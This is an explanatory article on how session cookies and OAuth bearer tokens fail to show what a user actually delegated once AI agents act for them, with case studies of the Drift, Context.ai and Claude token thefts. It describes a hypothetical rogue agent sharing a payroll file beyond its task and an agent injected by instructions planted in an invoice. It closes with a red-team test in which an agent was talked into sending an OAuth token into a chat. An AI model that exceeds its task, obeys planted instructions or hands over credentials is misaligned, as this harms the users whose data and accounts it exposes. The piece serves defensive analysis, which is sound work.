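# How session-based authentication fails AI agents: stolen tokens, rogue agents and prompt injection

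## What a session token proves and what it leaves open

Websites usually recognise a user from one page to the next through session-based authentication. The user logs in once, and the server issues a session token, a value that later requests carry in place of a login. The server treats any request with the token as the user's own. This works well as long as the person who logged in is also the one making the requests.

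When AI agents act for users, a valid session token is weaker evidence that the user asked for a particular action. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, for example by opening files, reading mail, filling in forms or sending messages. To do this for a user, it needs the user's access. It may work inside a browser where the user is already logged in, or use a connector, which links an AI assistant to another service such as mail or file storage. Either way, the service receives requests with valid tokens. It identifies the same user whether the user made the request, a thief copied the token, an agent went beyond its task, or an agent obeyed instructions that a stranger had planted in a web page. Servers usually check whether the user is allowed to take an action, but rarely whether the user asked this agent to take it.

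### From login to cookie

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, has almost no memory of its own. Cookies supply it. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, set out how they work in the internet standard also known as RFC 6265. Applied to a login, the steps are these:

1. The user submits a name and password, and the server checks them.
2. The server opens a record for the session, with the user's name in it, and generates an identifier that points to the record.
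3. The server's response includes a line headed "Set-Cookie" with the identifier. The browser stores it, along with the server's rules on which addresses the cookie applies to and when it expires.
4. On each later request to those addresses, the browser adds a line headed "Cookie" with the same identifier.
5. The server looks up the record, finds the user's name and carries on as though the user had just logged in.

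Barth's sample session identifier is `31d4d96e407aad42`. Those sixteen characters are all that connects the login to everything that happens afterwards. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier.

In step 4, the browser adds the cookie automatically, whether the request began with a click, a redirect or a form on another site's page. Barth calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that applies to every request a program makes without anyone selecting it for that request. The W3C, which develops web standards, describes the traditional behaviour of cookies in the same terms, and the revised cookie standard, the IETF's *Cookies*, still includes a section on the problem. The best-known abuse of ambient authority is cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another.

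Barth's explanation of the weakness also applies to agents. A web request uses the web address to identify what to act on and the cookie to supply permission to act. Because the two are separate, they can come from different people. An attacker can choose the address, and the victim's browser then adds the victim's cookie.

A server can encrypt and sign its cookies to prevent an outsider from forging or altering them, but Barth notes that an attacker can still move a cookie to another browser or replay it later. The signature proves that the server issued the value, but not who is presenting it now, so the server may accept a stolen cookie.

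### How OAuth extends the pattern to applications

A cookie connects a browser to a site, but an application that wanted to use someone's account at another service used to ask for their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the application had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, and the user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which locked out every other application too.

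OAuth gives an application a token instead of the user's password. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends her browser to an authorization server that the photo site trusts. She logs in there, so the printing service never handles her password, and approves the request. The authorization server then sends a short-lived code back through her browser. The printing service exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents to the photo site to fetch the pictures.

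She has given the application an OAuth grant, a standing permission to use her account. Each access token under the grant has a scope, the class of operations it permits, such as reading mail, and an expiry time, which is 3,600 seconds in Hardt's sample response. When the token expires, the application can get a new one with the same or narrower scope by using a refresh token, a second credential sent only to the authorization server. The user doesn't need to be present, so the application can still be getting new access tokens months after she gave permission for one purpose, unless she or the service withdraws it.

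Connectors run on such grants. The user approves access to a mailbox or a file store once, and the assistant's operator holds the tokens.

Most of these tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. The standard does not require proof of possession, a check that the presenter also holds a secret key bound to the token. An ordinary session cookie works the same way, so what follows applies to both.

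### Three questions

Security engineers have long kept two checks apart. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization decides whether a particular action on a particular object is allowed. A request that an agent sends raises a further matter, delegation, which is the user's transfer of limited authority to an agent for a task. So there are three things to ask about any request:

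- Who logged in?
- What may that user do?
- Did the user delegate this action to this actor?

Servers normally check whether a token is valid and whether it permits the operation, but not whether the user asked for the operation. The error messages that Jones and Hardt define cover malformed requests, tokens that are expired, revoked or otherwise invalid, and tokens whose scope is too small for the operation. A competent file service will also check whether the user may open the file. But there is no error for a request the user never asked for if the token is valid, its scope is sufficient and the user has the right to open the file.

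OAuth partly answers the third question, because a grant records that the user allowed a named application to perform a class of operations. But the user approved that class before the task existed, and the grant does not show whether a given operation is part of something she wanted done. The bearer rule weakens even this partial answer, because the party presenting the token may not be the application that received it.

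*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between holding a valid token and having delegated authority for a specific request. It recommends checking, at every tool call, whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. In the reviewers' judgement, few documented deployments can reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. This is an informed judgement from a narrative review of 89 sources, not a survey of systems in use.

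### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

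The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong, without any malfunction, when somebody gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. He says the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the customer who ran it and Tymshare, but had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. The term "confused deputy" comes from this case and describes a program that a party with less authority leads into misusing its own.

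The obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's directory, since customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Banning the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and permit its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because he had none. Barth similarly suggests including a secret in a web address, so that anyone who names a resource must also hold permission to use it, though he adds that this is no panacea. Hardy was an architect at a firm with its own capability-based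 operating system, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for capabilities somewhat, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on that solution.

Two of the eight rules of thumb for designers in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) help explain what went wrong. Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with only the privileges the job needs.

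Tymshare's compiler broke the second rule because it needed to write to only one file but could write to a whole directory. A narrower permission would have protected the billing records but not the statistics file. The compiler had to be able to write to that file, so a customer could still have named it as the place for debugging output, as Hardy warns. Least privilege limits what a confused deputy can damage, but the deputy can still misuse the permissions it needs.

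Saltzer and Schroeder write that complete mediation implies a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. Tymshare's operating system did run a check, but it fell short of this principle because it identified the compiler as the source, when the source that mattered was the customer.

### Dana's invoices

Suppose that Dana keeps the accounts at a small company. Her login to the company's file service opens the invoices and the payroll, and she may share files with outside addresses because the company uses an outside accountant. One morning she asks an agent in her browser to summarise September's invoices. A few minutes later the file service receives this request:

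```
POST /files/payroll-september/share
Host: files.example.com
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42

recipient=r.lang@outside.example
```

The session is live. Dana may open the payroll file and Dana may share it. The server shares it.

At least four histories can lie behind those lines.

| Origin of the request | What happened | The fact that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | She remembered that the accountant needed the payroll, and shared it herself. | A person at Dana's computer chose this action. |
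| A token thief | Someone copied the cookie from her laptop and is using it elsewhere. | The device presenting the token is not the one on which Dana logged in. |
| A rogue agent | The agent judged that its summary would be better if an outside bookkeeper compared the invoices with the payroll. | Dana's task was to summarise invoices, and covered neither this file nor any sending. |
| An injected agent | One of the invoices contained text telling its reader to forward the payroll, and the agent complied. | The instruction came from a document and not from Dana. |

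A rogue agent here is one that uses valid credentials to do more than its user asked. This can happen without an outside attacker. An injected agent has undergone prompt injection, meaning it has treated text in something it read as instructions.

In each case, the server receives a valid token, the name of a file, an operation and a recipient. It also receives circumstantial evidence, such as the network address and the browser's description of itself. This evidence can help detect a thief, whose request may come from a country Dana has never visited, but a thief can imitate it, and Dana's own requests may come from a new country when she travels. It doesn't help with the other two failures, because an agent working in Dana's browser uses her network address, browser and cookie.

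When the assistant uses a connector, it presents an access token that the authorization server issued to the assistant's application, so the file service can distinguish that application's requests from clicks in Dana's own browser. The service still cannot tell an agent following Dana's instructions from one that has gone rogue or been hijacked by prompt injection. It also cannot recognise a thief who has stolen the token from the assistant's operator and presents it in the same way.

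Refusing every request from an agent would not solve the problem either, because some are legitimate. Dana might then have also asked the agent to send the payroll to the accountant. That would be a proper delegation, and the agent would send the same request as in the rogue and injected cases.

The facts in the table's last column exist outside the file service. The key that could identify Dana's laptop would have to be on the laptop. Her instruction is in her conversation with the agent. Finding out whether the agent got the idea of sending the payroll from her or from an invoice requires knowing what text it had read by then, which only the software running the agent might be able to reconstruct. Surapani and colleagues make a related distinction between a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where each piece of content came from, and they argue that a sound decision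 needs both. A token that names the task would give the server some of the first record, but the second is harder to supply.

Of the three failures, only prompt injection makes the agent a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because whoever wrote the invoice has no access to the payroll and uses Dana's access through the agent. A rogue agent acts only for its user but misjudges what that user wants, and a token thief acts without a deputy. All three are still unauthorized by the 1975 definition, because Saltzer and Schroeder use that word for anything that goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, even if the system's rules permit it.

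### Whether human sessions have the same gap

The same problem arises without agents. If Dana leaves her laptop unlocked and a colleague shares the payroll from it, the server receives the same request as if she had shared it herself. It also receives that request if a con artist telephones Dana and persuades her to share the payroll, although this time she really did make it. Bearer tokens worked for any holder long before anyone connected a language model to a mailbox, and Saltzer and Schroeder already thought the biggest complication in shared systems was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user. A sceptic could therefore argue that agents add only a new name for an old risk that everybody had accepted.

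The sceptic is right that agents did not create the bearer rule, and that a cookie is no easier to replay when its owner uses an agent. Agents also don't change what Dana is allowed to do. A company that lets its bookkeeper send payroll files to outside addresses takes on a risk whether or not she uses an agent.

Before agents, the person who logged in also chose each action. Unless somebody had stolen or borrowed the session, a server could infer what the user wanted from her clicks, roughly but well enough for most purposes. Surapani and colleagues observe that with an agent, four parties may all be distinct: the user who requested the task, the party that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. The inference then fails even when nobody has stolen or borrowed the session.

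Untrusted text is probably the largest part of the change. Dana reads invoices too, and some of them may be fraudulent, but she would find it odd if one told her to post the payroll to a stranger. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of the invoice as text, and nothing about the text guarantees that the model will act only on the request. Outsiders can therefore send an agent instructions through the mailbox or folder it needs for its work. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an inbox, which the user authorises the agent to read and which anyone who can send mail can write to.

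Access to many services adds to the problem. A browser session usually opens one service, while an agent may be connected to mail, files, a calendar and a payment system at once, and combine them in a single task. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The study counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only read data. The count doesn't show how many tools any one agent can reach, but it suggests that adding another now takes little effort. Like the new permission at Tymshare, each added tool is harmless for its own purpose but can make an older, correct arrangement unsafe.

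Speed affects whether anyone can intervene more than it affects whether a request is legitimate. A person sharing files by hand can share a few a minute and may notice a mistake after the first. A program that sent one request a second would send 3,600 during the one-hour life of Hardt's sample access token. The same expiry time therefore limits the damage software can do much less than the damage a person can do by hand.

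The sceptic's case is strongest for plain token theft, since the missing check is the same one as before. But what thieves can steal is now more valuable. An AI vendor may hold, in one place, connector tokens for many customers' accounts at many other services, and under the bearer rule each token works for whoever copies it.

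## OAuth tokens stolen from AI vendors: Drift in 2025 and Context.ai in 2026

Two breaches show what a thief can do with the tokens that an AI vendor holds for its customers. In August 2025, a thief used tokens from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites, to copy customer records from many of those companies' accounts. In early 2026, a thief took tokens from Context.ai, a small maker of AI office software, and reached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, through one employee's Google account. No AI model misbehaved in either case. The thieves wanted the stored tokens, which would have been just as useful to them if the products had contained no AI.

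### How the thief reached Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent owned by Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Customers could connect Drift to their accounts at other services, especially Salesforce, where companies keep records of customers, sales and support requests. Drift held tokens for these connections.

Salesloft described the theft on its security page, the *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the thief had access to the company's account at GitHub, a service for storing source code, and downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The thief then entered Drift's environment at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. Mandiant, the incident-response firm Salesloft hired, dated the whole intrusion from March 22 to September 5. It found that the thief had used GitHub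 personal access tokens, which stand in for a developer's login, and had copied both code and stored secrets.

Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop for *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of every organization linked to Drift. His account is compatible with Salesloft's but omits the months the thief spent in GitHub. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the thief got into GitHub, and Mandiant's closing summary doesn't explain it either.

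The credential used at GitHub was a valid personal access token, and GitHub accepted it as it would have from the developer. Mandiant's summary lists calls from Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address, among the suspicious activity. An unexpected guest user was another warning sign. Salesloft has not said which credential the attacker used to enter the AWS environment. It may have come from the secrets copied earlier, but that is a guess.

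### Ten days in Salesforce

Google analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief then used the tokens against Salesforce customers from August 8 or earlier until at least August 18. The thief first ran queries to count a company's accounts, potential sales, users and support cases, then exported records in bulk and searched them for more credentials, including passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The thief also deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived.

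Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a log of the theft precise to the second. The company, which runs and protects internet traffic for other companies, used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. On August 12, at 22:14 UTC, the thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential, and one second later requested a list of every kind of record it held. Two days later the thief counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. The thief was then inactive for almost 48 hours. On August 16 the thief counted the support cases, and on August 17 exported their text in three minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

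When Cloudflare searched the same text, it found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs present in place of a login. Customers sometimes paste tokens into support requests, so a thief could use one stolen token to collect many more. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the 104 tokens and replaced them all.

Salesforce had checked that the token was live and that Drift's account could read support cases. Both were true. Three signals could still have exposed the thief:

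- Drift's own traffic came from a known set of network addresses, while the thief used rented cloud servers and Tor.
- One of the thief's programs gave its name as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which is not a name one would expect from a chat agent.
- A chat agent has little reason to count every record in the account and then export all the support cases.

The first signal did stop the thief at Okta, which sells login and identity software. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce account. They failed because Okta had set Salesforce to refuse connections from unapproved addresses. Okta has a commercial reason to advertise this, but the comparison with Cloudflare is still useful because the vendor, the service and the type of credential were the same. Okta's later post, *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), adds that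 Drift's address ranges were available before the attack, so a Salesforce customer could have set up this check in advance. However, Okta says that doing so took significant effort and that many other services don't offer the check. The check also wouldn't stop a thief who could send requests from the vendor's own servers.

Larsen and colleagues write that on August 9 the thief also used tokens from a feature called Drift Email to read mail in "a very small number" of accounts at Google Workspace, Google's mail and file service for organizations. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed mail account even though the thief had not reached its Salesforce data. Salesloft had at first told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected, but on August 28 Google advised every Drift customer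 to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift application's active tokens on August 20, and Google told CyberScoop that the attacks then stopped. Cloudflare did not hear that it was a victim until August 23, six days after the thief exported its data.

The usual victim count comes from Austin Larsen of Google, who told CyberScoop of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", and Cloudflare refers to hundreds of victims. Later accounts often drop the word "potentially". Konthalapally's *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* says that attackers compromised more than 700 organizations, as does Okta's second post. It is safest to treat 700 as an early estimate of how many organizations the thief may have reached, not as a count of confirmed thefts.

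### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

The Context.ai breach passed through more companies. In June 2025 Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite", whose agents helped users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. An optional feature let the agents act in the user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

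The table below shows the thief's route. The signals in the last column are inferences from how such systems work, except that Context.ai noticed the intrusion into its AWS environment.

| Step | Credential presented | Check it passed | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into Context.ai's AWS environment | Undisclosed, perhaps one that malware had copied from an employee | Undisclosed | Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March 2026, but not the loss of tokens |
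| Into a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account | An OAuth token that Context.ai held | The token was valid and its permissions were broad | Requests from addresses that Context.ai did not use |
| Into the employee's Vercel account | Undisclosed | Vercel accepted the thief as the employee | A login from an unfamiliar device |
| Into Vercel's internal systems and customers' settings | Access gained through the employee's account | That access was enough to read the settings | One account reading settings across many customers' projects |

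The beginning of the chain is the least certain part. The security firm Hudson Rock found that Lumma Stealer, malware that copies saved credentials from a computer, had infected a Context.ai employee's machine in February 2026, and called this the "likely" origin of the breach (*Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*, 2026). CyberScoop added that the employee had been searching for ways to cheat in the game Roblox. The stolen credentials included some for Google Workspace, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026). Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement as a source, but that statement does not mention malware. In it, Context.ai confirms only that someone entered its AWS environment. It adds that the intruder "likely" took tokens belonging to some of its users and appears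 to have used one to access Vercel's Google Workspace.

Vercel (2026) confirms in its security bulletin that the thief then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel has not explained how the thief got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests the thief may have used single sign-on, credentials found in mail or files, or another connected tool.

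An attacker who can read a user's email can often get into that user's other accounts, because many services let users log in through an emailed link. Composio (2026), a company that supplies connectors to AI agents, reported that the attacker in its May 2026 breach had obtained OAuth tokens for some employees' Gmail accounts and used emailed login links to enter other systems. Composio's report doesn't show what happened at Vercel.

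Inside Vercel, the thief looked for environment variables, the settings an application reads when it runs. These often include database passwords and keys to other services. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" to prevent anyone from reading its value later, but this option was off by default at the time of the breach, according to Trend Micro. The thief listed and decrypted variables that customers hadn't marked. Vercel calls unmarked variables "non-sensitive", even if they contain database passwords.

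Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers. After searching its logs more widely, it reported in late April that the same incident had compromised a small number of additional accounts. It also reported that another small group showed signs of compromise that seemed unrelated and did not appear to have started on Vercel's systems. Vercel has since listed "stronger defaults" for environment variables among its product changes. It declared its remedial work complete and closed the incident on October 16, 2026.

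Larger claims about the breach come only from people who said they were the attackers. A seller claiming a link to ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, posted on a hacking forum that they had about 580 employee records, source code and internal tokens from Vercel. Trend Micro treats these claims and an alleged $2 million ransom demand as unverified, and notes that known members of the group denied involvement. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check the software packages it publishes and found no tampering. This makes it less likely that a corrupted package spread to other companies, which was the most alarming possibility, but it doesn't show whether the seller had the other data.

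According to Trend Micro, a Vercel customer reported receiving a warning from OpenAI on April 10 about a leaked key that the customer said had only ever existed at Vercel. Vercel disclosed the breach nine days later. If the customer is right, at least one stolen key was already circulating before anyone told Vercel's customers to replace theirs. This is a single, unconfirmed report, and it does not show when Vercel knew about the breach.

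### Why a second factor and a new password did not help

A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, protects the login, but a thief who presents a copied token skips that step. Drift's connection to Salesforce also had to work between two servers with nobody present, so Salesforce could not have asked anyone for a code. A second factor could still have helped elsewhere, for instance if the thief entered Context.ai with a stolen password, or if Vercel had required a fresh factor before letting the employee's account into its internal systems.

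Changing a password does little for a similar reason. OAuth separates an application's access from the user's password. This lets a user change her password without disconnecting her applications, but a stolen token keeps working too. Trend Micro lists surviving password changes as a general property of OAuth access. A service may still cancel some grants when the password changes, so an administrator can't rely on either outcome.

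Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context.ai Incident Means for You* that when a user approves an application, Google issues access tokens and refresh tokens, which the application stores on its own servers. A thief who copies a refresh token can keep renewing access as the application would. The authorization server may also require the application's secret, but a thief who has broken into the vendor's servers may find it there too.

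Cloudflare's log fits this pattern, since the thief returned over five days. Cloudflare does not say whether the thief used a refresh token, but Salesloft revoked both access and refresh tokens. Salesloft also replaced the application's own keys, which it says invalidated every affected OAuth token at once.

A stolen token has to be revoked at the service that accepts it. Context.ai shut down the affected AWS environment after it discovered the intrusion in March, but the thief already had copies of the tokens, and closing the vendor's servers does not stop Google from accepting them. Context.ai did not learn until April, with information from Vercel, that tokens had probably been stolen. In the meantime, its users had no warning to withdraw the access they had granted.

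Composio's breach shows that revoking stolen tokens can be difficult even when a vendor knows which ones were taken. The company reported the leak of 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 others. It warned users that deleting a connection on Composio does not necessarily invalidate the token at the other service. For under 5% of connections, Composio could not revoke the token at all. Google, for example, refuses revocation requests for some applications that an administrator has approved for a whole organization. The token remains valid, so the administrator has to remove the application. Composio also limited its customers' own keys to network addresses that each customer had used in the two weeks before the breach. This blocked some legitimate customers whose addresses had changed, a common drawback of the check that protected Okta.

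### What AI products add to an old kind of theft

Supply-chain theft, in which an attacker goes through a supplier to reach its customers, is older than AI agents. In April 2022 attackers stole OAuth tokens issued to Heroku and Travis CI, two services for software developers, and used them to copy private code from dozens of organizations on GitHub. Patch Day Alert's *The Vercel breach is the Heroku/Travis CI playbook* presents the 2026 breach as a repeat of that attack. More recent cases can also be explained without AI. In October 2025 attackers took tokens from Gainsight, a maker of customer-management software, and used them against its customers' Salesforce accounts. In June 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), attackers used an old test credential to get into Klue, another application connected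 to Salesforce, and did much the same.

This comparison is right about the mechanism. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, likewise rules out prompt injection and a fault in a language model as the cause in its post *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth Hoarding Problem*. If Drift had been a chatbot with a fixed script, the thief could have taken the same tokens in the same way. The same checks, such as a restriction on network addresses or proof of possession, would also have stopped the thief.

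A stolen grant is likely to give an attacker more access when it comes from an AI product. The printing service in Hardt's example needs only a user's photographs, so its designer can ask for a narrow permission. The designer of an office agent doesn't know whether the next request will concern a spreadsheet, a calendar or last year's mail. It is easiest to ask for everything at the start, as with "Allow All" at Context.ai. An agent that works while its user is away also needs a way to renew its access, so the vendor has a reason to keep refresh tokens on its servers. Ordinary office software sometimes asks for broad access and keeps refresh tokens too, so the difference is one of degree.

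Connector companies concentrate the risk further, because one company may hold grants for the users of many different agents. Composio said the leaked connections made up about 0.3% of its active total, which implies between 1.4 and 2 million connections at a single company, though each may open only one account. Unlike in the two main cases, the attacker's route included an AI product. The attacker gained a foothold in an internal agent that monitored Composio's systems and used it to reach more powerful systems. Composio has not said whether the agent's model followed malicious instructions or the software around it failed.

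Agents may also make a thief harder to notice. *The modern attack chain*, a Help Net Security column by a writer whose company sells protection for Google Workspace, notes that an agent may search mail and files and then act on what it finds, as an attacker would. Counting every record and exporting all the support cases was strange behaviour for Drift, but it could be routine for an office agent that a manager has asked to analyse a year of complaints. A service watching for unusual activity would then have to rely more on where the request came from, or on some record of what the manager had asked for.

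## Claude login sessions copied by malware, August 2026

In late August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, warned some customers that malware had copied session tokens from their browsers. An attacker had then used the customers' accounts to run work on Claude at their expense. In the Drift and Context.ai breaches, thieves took tokens from vendors' servers instead.

### What Anthropic told its users

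Anthropic sent the warning by email, and a recipient posted it on Reddit. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) quotes it at length. Anthropic wrote that a "bad actor" was using infostealers to steal Claude login sessions and use the victims' usage allowances. Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and other credentials from a computer and sends them to an attacker. Anthropic named six, five for Windows and one for Macs. They included Lumma, which Hudson Rock had found on a Context.ai employee's machine.

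Infostealers collect whatever data they find and are not specific to Claude. Anthropic told victims that such malware usually arrives with an unofficial download or a malicious app, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*. One recipient of the message traced the infection to a pirated game. Kovacs, in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*, adds that Anthropic believed the attacker had picked the Claude sessions out of data that the malware had already harvested. The malware could therefore have been on a computer long before the attacker accessed the Claude account, and Paganini (2026), in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*, quotes Anthropic's caution that the infection might have been there "for some time".

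Paid Claude plans have usage limits that refill over time. Anthropic told victims that if their limits had seemed to refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude, the thefts were the likely cause. Malwarebytes explains that subscribers can also buy credits in advance to continue past the limit, and can set their account to buy more whenever the balance runs low. A thief using an account with this setting could trigger purchases on the victim's card. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved cards from the affected accounts and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorized.

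Press reports from August and September 2026 give no number of victims. Two studies from the same period look more broadly at how many AI sessions criminals had obtained. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines infostealer data from 5,871 infected computers, which someone had released free on Telegram on August 2. The data contained 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 of the machines, or about 7%, and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. The security firm SOCRadar searched 90 days of stolen data for company email addresses and found exposed AI accounts at 482 companies, according to Infobae's *Cómo evitar que los hackers roben tu cuenta de IA* (2026). Most of those companies had an exposed ChatGPT or OpenAI session, while Claude hardly appeared. SOCRadar took Claude's near absence as a sign of AI use that employers don't know about, not of better security. Neither study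 shows how many of the sessions anyone used.

eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of Grant De Swardt, an AI consultant in the UK whose usage rose from 45% to 55% of his limit after he had stopped his Claude services. Anthropic told him that someone had used a stolen session key to create OAuth tokens for Claude Code, its coding agent. De Swardt disputes that he was compromised. Anthropic told TechCrunch that its investigation pointed to malware on users' devices rather than a flaw in Claude, but outsiders cannot check that against Anthropic's records.

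If Anthropic was right about the tokens, the attacker had used a copied cookie to create a new OAuth grant. Ending a browser session does not necessarily cancel grants created from it, so a service cleaning up after such a theft has to look for both stolen sessions and the grants made from them.

### Why a copied cookie was enough

A website checks the password and second factor only at login, so an attacker who loads a copied cookie into another browser doesn't need either one. Security researchers call this replaying the cookie.

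The attacker needs extra tools, but criminals can get them easily. Okta describes browsers built to load stolen session data and send traffic through intermediary computers. The intermediary can make the attacker appear to be near the victim, which defeats the common check for users who seem to have travelled impossibly fast.

Encrypting a token doesn't stop a thief from replaying it, as Barth warned. Okta's researchers found 2,937 encrypted login tokens in the Telegram data, most of them issued by OpenAI. A thief might still have been able to use any that had not expired.

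In 2024, Google also introduced encryption for the data Chrome stores on the user's computer, but infostealer developers soon found ways around it. In their presentation *Device-Bound Session Credentials*, Google engineers Birgisson and Monsen (2023) explain why this kind of defence is weak. The browser needs access to a bearer token to send it, and it can't protect data it can access from malware running with the same privileges.

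Anthropic could stop the stolen cookies from working by ending the sessions on its own servers, but it could not remove the malware. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* points out that the next login on a still-infected computer creates a new cookie for the malware to copy. Anthropic therefore advised victims to remove the malware before securing their email account and adding a card again. Changing the password alone may achieve nothing, as with stolen OAuth tokens.

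### Whether the thief could reach mail and files

eSecurity Planet warns that an employee's compromised assistant account could give an attacker access to business data and connected tools. Infobae reports that a stolen session for Zapier, a service that automates work across applications, carries standing permission to use the customer records, mail and file storage that the user has connected. An attacker could schedule automatic data exports without stealing any other credentials.

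The same route is plausible for an assistant with connectors. The thief enters the account with the copied cookie and asks the assistant to search the mailbox. The assistant's operator then presents its own OAuth token to the mail service, as it would for the real user. The thief never holds the mail token. The request comes from the operator's usual servers, so the restriction on network addresses that protected Okta from the Drift thief would not help.

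The thief may still get little or nothing through connectors if the user set up none or limited their access to a few files. The assistant may also ask for approval before it uses a connector, although a thief in the account could perhaps give that approval. Even without connectors, the thief may be able to read earlier conversations and uploaded documents.

The reports on the Claude thefts describe an attacker using up the victims' usage and, in De Swardt's case, creating tokens for Claude Code, but they don't describe anyone reading mail or files through a connector. According to Engadget, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks have traced stolen AI accounts to services that pool them and resell cheap access to the models. Such a service needs computing capacity and has little use for a stranger's mail, so the attacker may not have been interested in it.

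This is only weak evidence that no one looked. A victim would notice a week's usage allowance disappearing, but a few mailbox searches would use very little of it. Bold Security's *Account confusion risk in Claude Connectors allows corporate data exfiltration* argues that companies' security teams rarely see which connectors employees use or what data passes through them. Bold Security is a vendor with a commercial interest in this problem, but if it is right, many employers would have had no record to check.

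There is also evidence from a different kind of attack that an attacker can reach a mailbox through an assistant session. eSecurity Planet reports that Check Point researchers found a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker run tasks in a victim's session and retrieve data from a connected Gmail account. The attack needed no stolen password, but it relied on that flaw, so it does not establish what someone with a copied Claude cookie could have done. A company that finds a stolen assistant session would be wise to treat the connected accounts as exposed until it can rule that out from their logs.

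### Agents that give credentials away

Infostealers take credentials from a browser's files. When an agent has access to credentials, attackers can also get them by asking the agent.

Okta's researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes one experiment in which the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to a computer, including Apple's password store. The researchers played an attacker who had taken over the owner's Telegram account. They persuaded the agent that its user understood the risks, and eventually got it to send an OAuth token from the computer into the chat. Clearing the agent's memory partway through helped because it left the agent with no record of what it had already done.

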